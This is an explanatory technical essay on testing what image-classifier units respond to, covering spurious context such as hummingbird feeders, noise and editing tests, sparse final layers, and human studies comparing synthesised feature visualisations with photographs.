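A high AUC doesn't rule out wrong labels. If a classifier gave every feeder a 70% probability of being a hummingbird and every hummingbird 99%, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the classifier would still label every feeder "hummingbird". Anyone checking a synthesised image should therefore also count the labels the classifier assigns, as MaungMaung and colleagues did.

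The components allow a further check on the synthesised image itself. To make a classifier less dependent on spurious features, Neuhaus and colleagues subtract the positive part of each spurious component from the class score:

$$z_c(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

This raised the first classifier's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the lost accuracy had come from test images of "balance beam" and "puck" in which cropping had often removed the object, so the classifier had used other features to label them correctly. One can apply the same subtraction to a synthesised hummingbird image. If "hummingbird" is no longer the top prediction, the label depended on the feeder component.

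Collecting photographs of a feature takes time. One shortcut is to generate them. MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image model on six photographs per class and used it to generate more. The ViT-B labelled 98% of the generated flower and feeder images "hummingbird", compared with 33% of the photographs. However, all four classifiers had misclassified each of the six photographs, so the generated images represent the worst cases.

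MaungMaung and colleagues also found that small changes to the feature can change the label, as when they recoloured a red flower. The classifier labelled a red feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack in the style of the red flower. A test of "flowers" should therefore use flowers like the ones in the synthesised picture.

The other shortcut is to remove the object from photographs of the class and use a model to fill the gap. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses this method to sort ImageNet classes by how often a ConvNeXt-Base still predicts them after the object is removed. Its ten examples of classes for which the classifier relies strongly on the object are nine dog breeds and the box turtle. Dog breeds are probably in this group because they appear in the same living rooms and gardens, so the classifier can't use the surroundings to distinguish a basset from a papillon.

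In some other datasets, the background helps classification more. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tests classifiers of crops and weeds on patches that contain mostly background. Accuracy on these patches stayed above chance for six of eight datasets. One of the six, OpenSprayer, had 70.2% accuracy on the patches and 93.4% on the full images. The patches may still contain a leaf or two of the plant, so the patch accuracies are upper limits on what the background alone contributes.

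### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

The tests so far ask whether the feature is sufficient for the label. One can also damage either the object or its surroundings and see which matters more. Singla and Feizi did this for 232 ImageNet classes, and their procedure again starts from penultimate units:

1. For each class, keep the five units with the largest mean contribution to its score.
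2. Show crowd workers the five images that excite each unit most, with heatmaps and a synthesised version, and ask whether the unit responds to the main object, to separate objects or to the background.
3. For each unit, take the 65 training images of the class that excite it most and use the unit's activation map as a soft mask $m$.
4. Add random noise $z$ where the mask is strong, as $x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$, and measure how far the accuracy falls.

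The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious for their class, including all five units for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Each label applies to one unit and one class, so a unit shared by several classes needs a separate label for each. For example, one unit responds to tree branches and causes confusion between titis, which are monkeys, and juncos, which are birds.

In the most striking case, the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated the comparison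 with noise of similar overall strength in both regions, so the larger area of the water doesn't explain the difference.

The classifier may still use the duck, despite the small drop for the head. The noise is weak enough to leave the head recognisable, and the body and wings remain intact. A classifier with several good cues can lose any one of them without changing its label. The large drop for the water is stronger evidence, because the label changed even though the duck was intact.

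Accuracy also misses effects that are too small to change the label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore count a feature as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class score:

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without feature $q$. Suppose "hummingbird" leads "jacamar" by 3 points, and removing the feeder lowers the hummingbird score by 2 without changing the other. The label stays the same, but the feeder supplied two thirds of the lead. If the jacamar score also falls by 2, the feeder made no difference between the two birds, so it is best to record the rivals' scores as well.

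Wang and Lu also show why one should remove the feature from the image rather than from a late layer. They ran a classifier on both versions of an image and copied the activations at the feature's position from the second run into the first. This undid most of the feature's effect on the score in early layers but little of it in later layers, because by then information about the feature had spread to other positions. Blanking the part of the last feature map that lies over the feeder could therefore suggest that the feeder is irrelevant when it isn't.

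Singla and Feizi designed their noise test for photographs. On a synthesised image, noise can also destroy fine patterns that raise the class score without depicting anything. If adding noise to the bird lowers the score, those pixels matter, but the classifier may be responding to these patterns rather than to the bird. Adding the same amount of noise to an empty part of the image gives a baseline, and repeating the test on photographs of the class is even safer.

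### Changing one unit in a real photograph

Noise damages whatever lies in a region. To change only what a particular unit responds to, Augustin and colleagues edit a photograph with a diffusion model. Leaving out a second penalty inside the diffusion model, the objective is

$$\max_x \; h_j(x) - \lambda\,\big\| S \odot (x - \hat x) \big\|^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the original photograph and $S$ is a mask that covers the object. The penalty applies only inside the mask, so the surroundings are free to change and the object is not. Maximising $-h_j$ with the same penalty gives the opposite edit.

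One unit that Singla and Feizi's workers had judged spurious adds or removes sand around a fiddler crab. Another, linked to "prairie chicken", adds or removes dry grass.

Augustin and colleagues also measured where each unit's activation came from in the edited images. For four units labelled spurious, between 77% and 86% of the activation came from outside the object, compared with between 31% and 50% for four labelled core. The gap supports the labels, but it is smaller than one might hope, partly because the penalty leaves little but the background to edit, even for a core unit.

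This test is useful when starting from a shared unit, because it shows what the unit detects in photographs of one chosen class. Increasing the flower unit's activation in photographs of hummingbirds should add red flowers around the bird. But the new flowers also activate other units, so the change in the classifier's confidence is not due to that unit alone.

Augustin and colleagues take the large changes in confidence as a strong sign that sand alone can trigger "fiddler crab". But all of these edits still contain the crab, so confirming this would require testing images without one, as they did with shark-free images for "great white shark".

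### A final layer with few units per class

In a standard classifier, hundreds of units can contribute to one class score, so checking five of them may miss the feature that matters. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduce the number of units each class uses. They keep the network up to its penultimate layer and fit a new final layer with an elastic net, which penalises the absolute and squared size of the weights. The penalty on absolute size sets most weights to exactly zero. With about 20 to 30 units per class on ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 falls only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

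The units that remain in the sparse final layer do determine the label. The sparse version's accuracy was 69.8% with only the ten largest weights per class and 10.8% with only the other weights. For the original final layer, the figures were 58.5% and 55.2%. Inspecting the ten most heavily weighted units of an ordinary classifier therefore reveals only part of the evidence, because the other units classify almost as accurately on their own.

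Wong and colleagues ran a user study to test whether this helps people understand the classifier. Participants saw visualisations of five randomly chosen units that support a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs the classifier would most strongly assign to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The study measured whether people could predict the classifier's output, which is closer to the third claim than whether they could name what a picture shows.

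Other participants looked for spurious features. They saw three photographs from each of two classes, all of which strongly activated the same unit. They described what the photographs had in common and said whether this was part of each object or of its surroundings. Using two classes helps because photographs of one class share many features, most of them unrelated to the unit. For a polysemantic unit, though, the two sets may have nothing in common, so people may find no pattern even if the unit responds to a clear feature in each class.

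Wong and colleagues then tested some of the answers by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The original classifier changed its prediction in only some of these cases. A sparse layer is a good way to find candidate features, but one has to confirm them on the classifier that produced the synthesised image.

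### Object and context together

Each of these tests compares some of the same four situations: the object with its usual context, the object alone, the context alone, and neither. Measuring all four is better. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of photographs that each of two classifiers labels "hummingbird".

| Photographs | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbirds among red flowers | 94 | 94 |
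| Hummingbirds on a plain background | 61 | 61 |
| Red flowers without hummingbirds | 38 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

For the first classifier, adding a hummingbird raises the figure by 94 − 38 = 56 points when there are flowers and by 61 − 2 = 59 points when there are none, an average of 57.5. Adding flowers raises it by 33 points with a hummingbird and by 36 without, an average of 34.5. Both features affect the figure, the bird more than the flowers, so a synthesised image of a hummingbird among flowers may accurately show what this classifier responds to.

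For the second classifier, the average effects are 75 points for the bird and 17 for the flowers. But flowers still raise the figure from 61% to 94% when a bird is present, so the synthesis may well produce the same picture as for the first classifier. Only the third row, not the picture, shows that flowers alone are often enough for the first classifier but almost never enough for the second.

With 100 photographs in each row, the first classifier's average effects have a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 57.5 from 34.5. Distinguishing an effect of 5 points from zero would require many more photographs.

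Real classifiers show a similar pattern. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the gaps to test object and background separately on 35 models. Placing the objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models still chose the correct class out of 1,000 13.3% of the time on average. The first constructed classifier thus relies on context much more than a typical model does for a typical class.

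When the models got the class wrong from the background alone, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. This suggests a background can narrow down the possible classes without identifying the right one. A synthesised background might do the same, and the classifier would then need the object only to choose between a few candidates.

Bersch and colleagues also placed objects on backgrounds from other classes. They measured how closely two classes are related by the angle between their weights in the final layers of ten classifiers. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the background became less related to the object, by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar. The choice of background for the second row of such a table therefore matters, because an unrelated background can lower accuracy more than removing the usual background does.

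*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports larger losses for simple classifiers built on recent image models and trained on full images to distinguish 80 kinds of object. Without context, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 50.8% for DINOv3-L and from 91.7% to 60.5% for DINOv2-G. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar look of an isolated object rather than from missing information. The same applies to the plain background in the constructed table, so the 61% in its second row could understate how well the classifier can recognize the bird alone.

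### When context becomes harmful

Arguably, this reliance on context is not a fault. People use context too, as Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge, and a small blurred bird at a feeder probably is a hummingbird. In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs of that class, so a classifier that infers "hummingbird" from a feeder has learned a real pattern in its data. An ImageNet classifier must also choose one of 1,000 classes, none of which is "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the least bad label available for a photograph of an empty feeder.

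Classifiers labelled some of the photographs by their context, even though the correct label was among the available classes. Neuhaus and colleagues found pictures of bees on a feeder that classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Classifiers also labelled photographs of fountains "fireboat", because of the water jet that often accompanies fireboats.

The rest of the objection is sound as long as context only adds to the evidence from the object. The second constructed classifier uses flowers this way, which seems harmless. Relying on context becomes harmful when the context alone makes the classifier predict the class. The amount of harm depends on how often the context occurs without the object. Ordinary test images don't reveal this frequency because they come from the same source as the training images.

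Suppose a garden camera takes 100 photographs of hummingbirds among red flowers and 1,000 of the flowers alone. The first classifier labels 94 of the hummingbird photographs and 380 of the flower-only photographs "hummingbird", so about 80% of its "hummingbird" labels are wrong. The second mislabels 30 of the flower-only photographs, so about a quarter of its "hummingbird" labels are wrong.

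## How far a synthesised image is evidence about the unit

A synthesised image shows one input that strongly excites a hidden unit, but someone studying a classifier usually wants to know how the unit responds to photographs. If the image reveals this, people who have seen it should be able to predict which of two new photographs excites the unit more.

### Predicting activations from reference images

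In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well synthesised images help people predict what activates feature maps in GoogLeNet. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of a map's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one from the top. In two conditions, they also saw nine reference images that activated the map strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These references were synthesised by Olah and colleagues' method in one condition and were photographs in the other. A third condition had no reference images.

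In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesised references, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without references. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthesised references and 91% with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. Maps hand-picked for being easy to interpret gave no significant advantage over random ones.

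With a single reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. This drop matters for polysemantic units because one image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the feature maps people found difficult often had very diverse reference images.

The test images were also photographs with extreme activations, which arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues answer that such explanations are meant to describe how units behave on natural inputs. That seems right, but the test is still easy, since participants could pass it for ResNet-50's unit 136 by recognising snow, without learning that the unit responds to dog-like animals at lower activations.

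The experiments averaged each map over all positions. ResNet-50 computes its penultimate units the same way, so the results are more relevant to those units than to AlexNet's fully connected units.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The usual argument for synthesised images is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces too, whereas an optimised image should contain only what excites the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this argument.

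They took photographs that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that excited the unit more. Each of five conditions had 50 participants:

- Synthesised references gave an accuracy of 67%.
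- Photographs, photographs blurred outside the most important patch, and a mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images all gave 66% to 67%.
- No references gave 60%.

Simply choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63%. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored at most six points higher, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

The results rule out a large advantage for synthesised images, but the margins of error were three to five points, so a difference of about five points could have gone undetected. The square also covers about a sixth of a 224 by 224 image, which is too large to separate an eye from the face around it.

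### Newer classifiers and newer methods

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine classifiers, 84 random units from each, and more than 1,900 crowd workers. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every classifier. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every classifier tested with both. The researchers did not synthesise images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

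Synthesised images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far better. Across classifiers, synthesised images became less helpful as ImageNet accuracy rose, while photographs showed no such trend. The synthesis method may explain part of this decline, since its developers tuned it mainly on GoogLeNet. The 80% accuracy with photographs is a best case, and accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs produced less extreme activations.

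VITAL did best among the newer synthesis methods in its own user studies, but those studies ranked the methods only against each other, not against photographs. A comparison with photographs would be hard to interpret anyway, because VITAL itself uses the image patches that most strongly activate the unit.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

An image can help people predict a unit's response even if the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, therefore compared the activations themselves. They synthesised images for GoogLeNet's class outputs, where the right content is known, and used rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activate a layer. The comparison can be written as

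$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{syn}}$ is the correlation between a synthesised image and photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A synthesised cat scores 1 if it activates a layer as real cats do, and 0 if it is no closer to real cats than photographs of aeroplanes are.

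The scores were close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs. Low scores in the early layers would be acceptable, since the images differ in texture, but the scores are also low in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The rise in the last third offers only limited reassurance, because the synthesis explicitly maximises an output computed from those layers.

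However, an image can show the right feature and still score low. A clean picture of a beak on a grey background could show exactly what activates a unit but score badly because it lacks the wings, branches and sky that activate other units in photographs of birds. The check is better at detecting unnatural processing than at identifying what a unit responds to.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations without much changing its behaviour on photographs. A visualisation is therefore weak evidence about a unit if it comes from someone with a reason to conceal what the network does.

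### What the maximum leaves open

Even a perfect synthesis method would give limited evidence about how a unit responds to other images. Suppose it finds the images with the unit's highest and lowest possible activations, and the two activations themselves. Guessing the midpoint as the activation $f(x)$ for a new image $x$ then gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error. The information does not even guarantee a correct answer to whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

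The reason is that many functions have the same extremes. Suppose a unit responds to a beak, $p$, and a feeder, $q$, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully visible). Two possible units are

$$f_1 = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,q, \qquad f_2 = 0.1\,p + 0.9\,q$$

Suppose two hidden units each reach their maximum activation of 1 when an image shows a beak and a feeder, and their minimum of 0 when it shows neither. For an image of a bird without a feeder, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. An image synthesised to maximise either unit correctly shows that both features raise the activation, but not which one raises it more.

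Among the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input number allow reliable prediction of $f(x)$, the unit's response to an image $x$. Knowing that the function is monotonic, convex or piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network, does not make the prediction reliable. If a function changes slowly enough between similar images, one can at least tell which extreme a new image is closer to. But adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers can react strongly to tiny changes in an image.

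Responding to an earlier version of this work, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) point out in *Prototype Generation* that test sets give no guarantee either, since two classifiers can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that synthesised images are useless. The 82% accuracy in the first human study suggests that real units are often more predictable than the worst case. But a random test set gives an estimate, with a margin of error, for other images from the same source because it is a sample of them. An image found by maximisation is not drawn from any such source, so its relevance to other images has to be shown separately.

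### Can synthesised images activate a network naturally?

Tagade and Rumbelow also dispute the measurements. Their method optimises the pixels directly to raise a class score, using a smoothness penalty and random transformations. They tested it on 11 classes in ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, and compared each synthesised image's activations with the average over 100 photographs of the class. The table gives the mean rank correlation over all layers.

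| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale used by Geirhos and colleagues, these averages are about 1.4 and 1.6. For three ResNet-18 classes, images made with Olah and colleagues' method had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for the new method. Maximising a class score therefore need not produce unnatural activations.

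A synthesised image can score above 1 without being more natural than a photograph. Photographs differ from their class average because of their poses and backgrounds, so a synthesised image without such details can be closer to the average than most real members of the class.

The similarity is also partly a result of how Tagade and Rumbelow chose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of shifts, rotations and rescalings on the "goldfish" class and kept the one with the highest correlation, which is the same measure they report. The results for 11 other classes and a second network show that the improvement was not specific to goldfish.

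Scaling also creates a difficulty for both sides, because it can make small differences in the early and middle layers look dramatic. Tagade and Rumbelow's unscaled correlations are close together through most of the network and separate clearly only near the end. If photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.50 and photographs of different classes 0.48, a synthesised image at 0.52 scores 2 and one at 0.46 scores −1.

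More importantly for shared units, both studies tested class outputs rather than hidden units. A hidden unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars has no single matching class to compare with, and an average over both kinds of photograph would resemble neither. A suitable check would compare the synthesised image with each group of the unit's top photographs separately.

Tagade and Rumbelow's best evidence is a prediction they made from their synthesised images. The image synthesised from ResNet-18 for "academic gown" showed a prominent face, and the one for "mortarboard" only a faint one. They predicted that a face would make the classifier mistake mortarboards for gowns. It recognised 92.3% of mortarboards photographed without a face and 70.5% of those photographed with one, and the average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.05 without a face and 0.25 with one.

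They also predicted, from the light skin of the face in the gown image, that the classifier would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. The recognition rates were 72.5% and 60%. With 50 photographs in each group, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In both cases the image suggested a hypothesis and photographs tested it, which is close to Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use such images to explore rather than to confirm.

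### Extreme images and random starts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a philosophical case against reading a unit's meaning from synthesised images. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it affects what the network does with the concept. Activation maximisation finds an extreme input that may be unlike those that normally activate the unit, and it does not test the effect of removing the unit. The image also changes with the starting point, the random seed and the exact objective, and people tend to see familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures.

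Freiesleben asks whether unrepresentative synthesised images show that a unit has any meaning. His example is one of Olah and colleagues' polysemantic units, for which different synthesis runs produced what might be cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

Variation between synthesis runs is hard to interpret by itself. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, some runs should produce a cat and others a car, so the variation could be correct. Photographs can help to check this. If photographs of both cats and cars excite the unit, the two synthesised images probably show real facets of its response. If another image seems to show a bee but no photograph of a bee excites the unit, the bee may be an artefact of the optimisation or imagined by the viewer.

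The point about removal is stronger because it cannot be settled from images. Settling it requires examining the unit's weights and measuring the effect of setting the unit to zero.

### Recognising planted features

In the studies so far, nobody knew in advance exactly which features the network had learned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created a test with known answers by training a ResNet-50 to associate 12 chosen features with unrelated classes. Four were small patches (such as a smiley), four were visual styles (such as wood grain), and four were everyday objects (such as a fork, which could make the network predict "cicada").

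*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a test of whether people could recognise planted features in images synthesised with seven existing methods. The 100 participants chose from eight possible features, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Four of the seven methods were forms of activation maximisation, two applied to the class score and two to penultimate units. To choose the units, Casper and colleagues doubled each unit's activation $h_j$ on validation photographs and kept the ten that raised the class score most. Doubling $h_j$ adds $w_{cj} h_j$ to the score, so this ranks the units by their mean contribution over all the photographs.

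The most successful existing method, which was not among these four, used an image generator to make a patch that causes the chosen prediction when placed in many different photographs. It may have done better because such a patch has to work alongside ordinary image content, whereas activation maximisation can alter the whole image. Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement in all the methods.

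Tagade and Rumbelow entered their method in the 2024 competition based on this benchmark. They warn that the method may miss a planted feature if the network has also learned many natural features for the class, unless one generates more images at once and carefully tunes a term that rewards diversity. An image for "cicada" can therefore show a cicada and no fork, although forks also lead to that label. Similarly, a picture of a turtle synthesised for a shared unit is no evidence that the unit is unresponsive to divers.

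The benchmark is only a rough guide to naturally learned features. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, although the four everyday objects triggered theirs in only 31% to 43% of validation photographs. Choosing from a list is also easier than naming a feature unprompted.

Synthesised images can be worth making, even though photographs are usually more informative, because they may show a feature that nobody thought to include in the probe set. The photographs that activate a unit most can reveal its response to forks, for example, only if the probe set contains forks.

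### What to report with an image

To judge a synthesised image, readers need to know how it compares with photographs and how its maker chose it. The table gives an invented example for the flower unit.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Activation | 14 for the image, compared with a maximum of 12 on 50,000 validation photographs and 11 on photographs of hummingbirds |
| Random starts | Ten starts, of which eight gave red flowers and two gave red ribbons; the image shown has the highest activation |
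| Prior | Weighted Fourier optimisation with random shifts and rescalings, 2,560 steps, no reference photographs |
| Natural examples | Nine photographs each from the top, middle and bottom of the unit's range, with their class labels |

An activation of 14 exceeds the unit's natural maximum, so a second image with activation capped at 12 is worth showing beside the first. If the objective includes a class constraint, the report should also give the constraint's strength and the resulting class score.

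The number of starts matters because rare results are easy to miss. If a unit produces ribbons in one run out of five, ten independent runs will produce none about 11% of the time. Reporting how many images were made, and why the one shown was chosen, also guards against showing only the most recognisable result.

A description of the prior needs to include any reference photographs and enough detail for someone else to repeat the synthesis. Also showing a second image made with a different prior is better still.

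The photographs that most strongly activate a unit serve as a check on its synthesised image. In the occlusion study, people who saw both photographs and synthesised images did no better than people who saw only one kind, so adding photographs may not make a reader's predictions more accurate. But it will reveal when a feature of the synthesised image, such as a ribbon, matches nothing in the natural images the unit responds to. If a unit responds to several groups of images, the photographs should include examples from every group. For a unit that responds to both turtles and divers, showing nine photographs of turtles would hide its response to divers.
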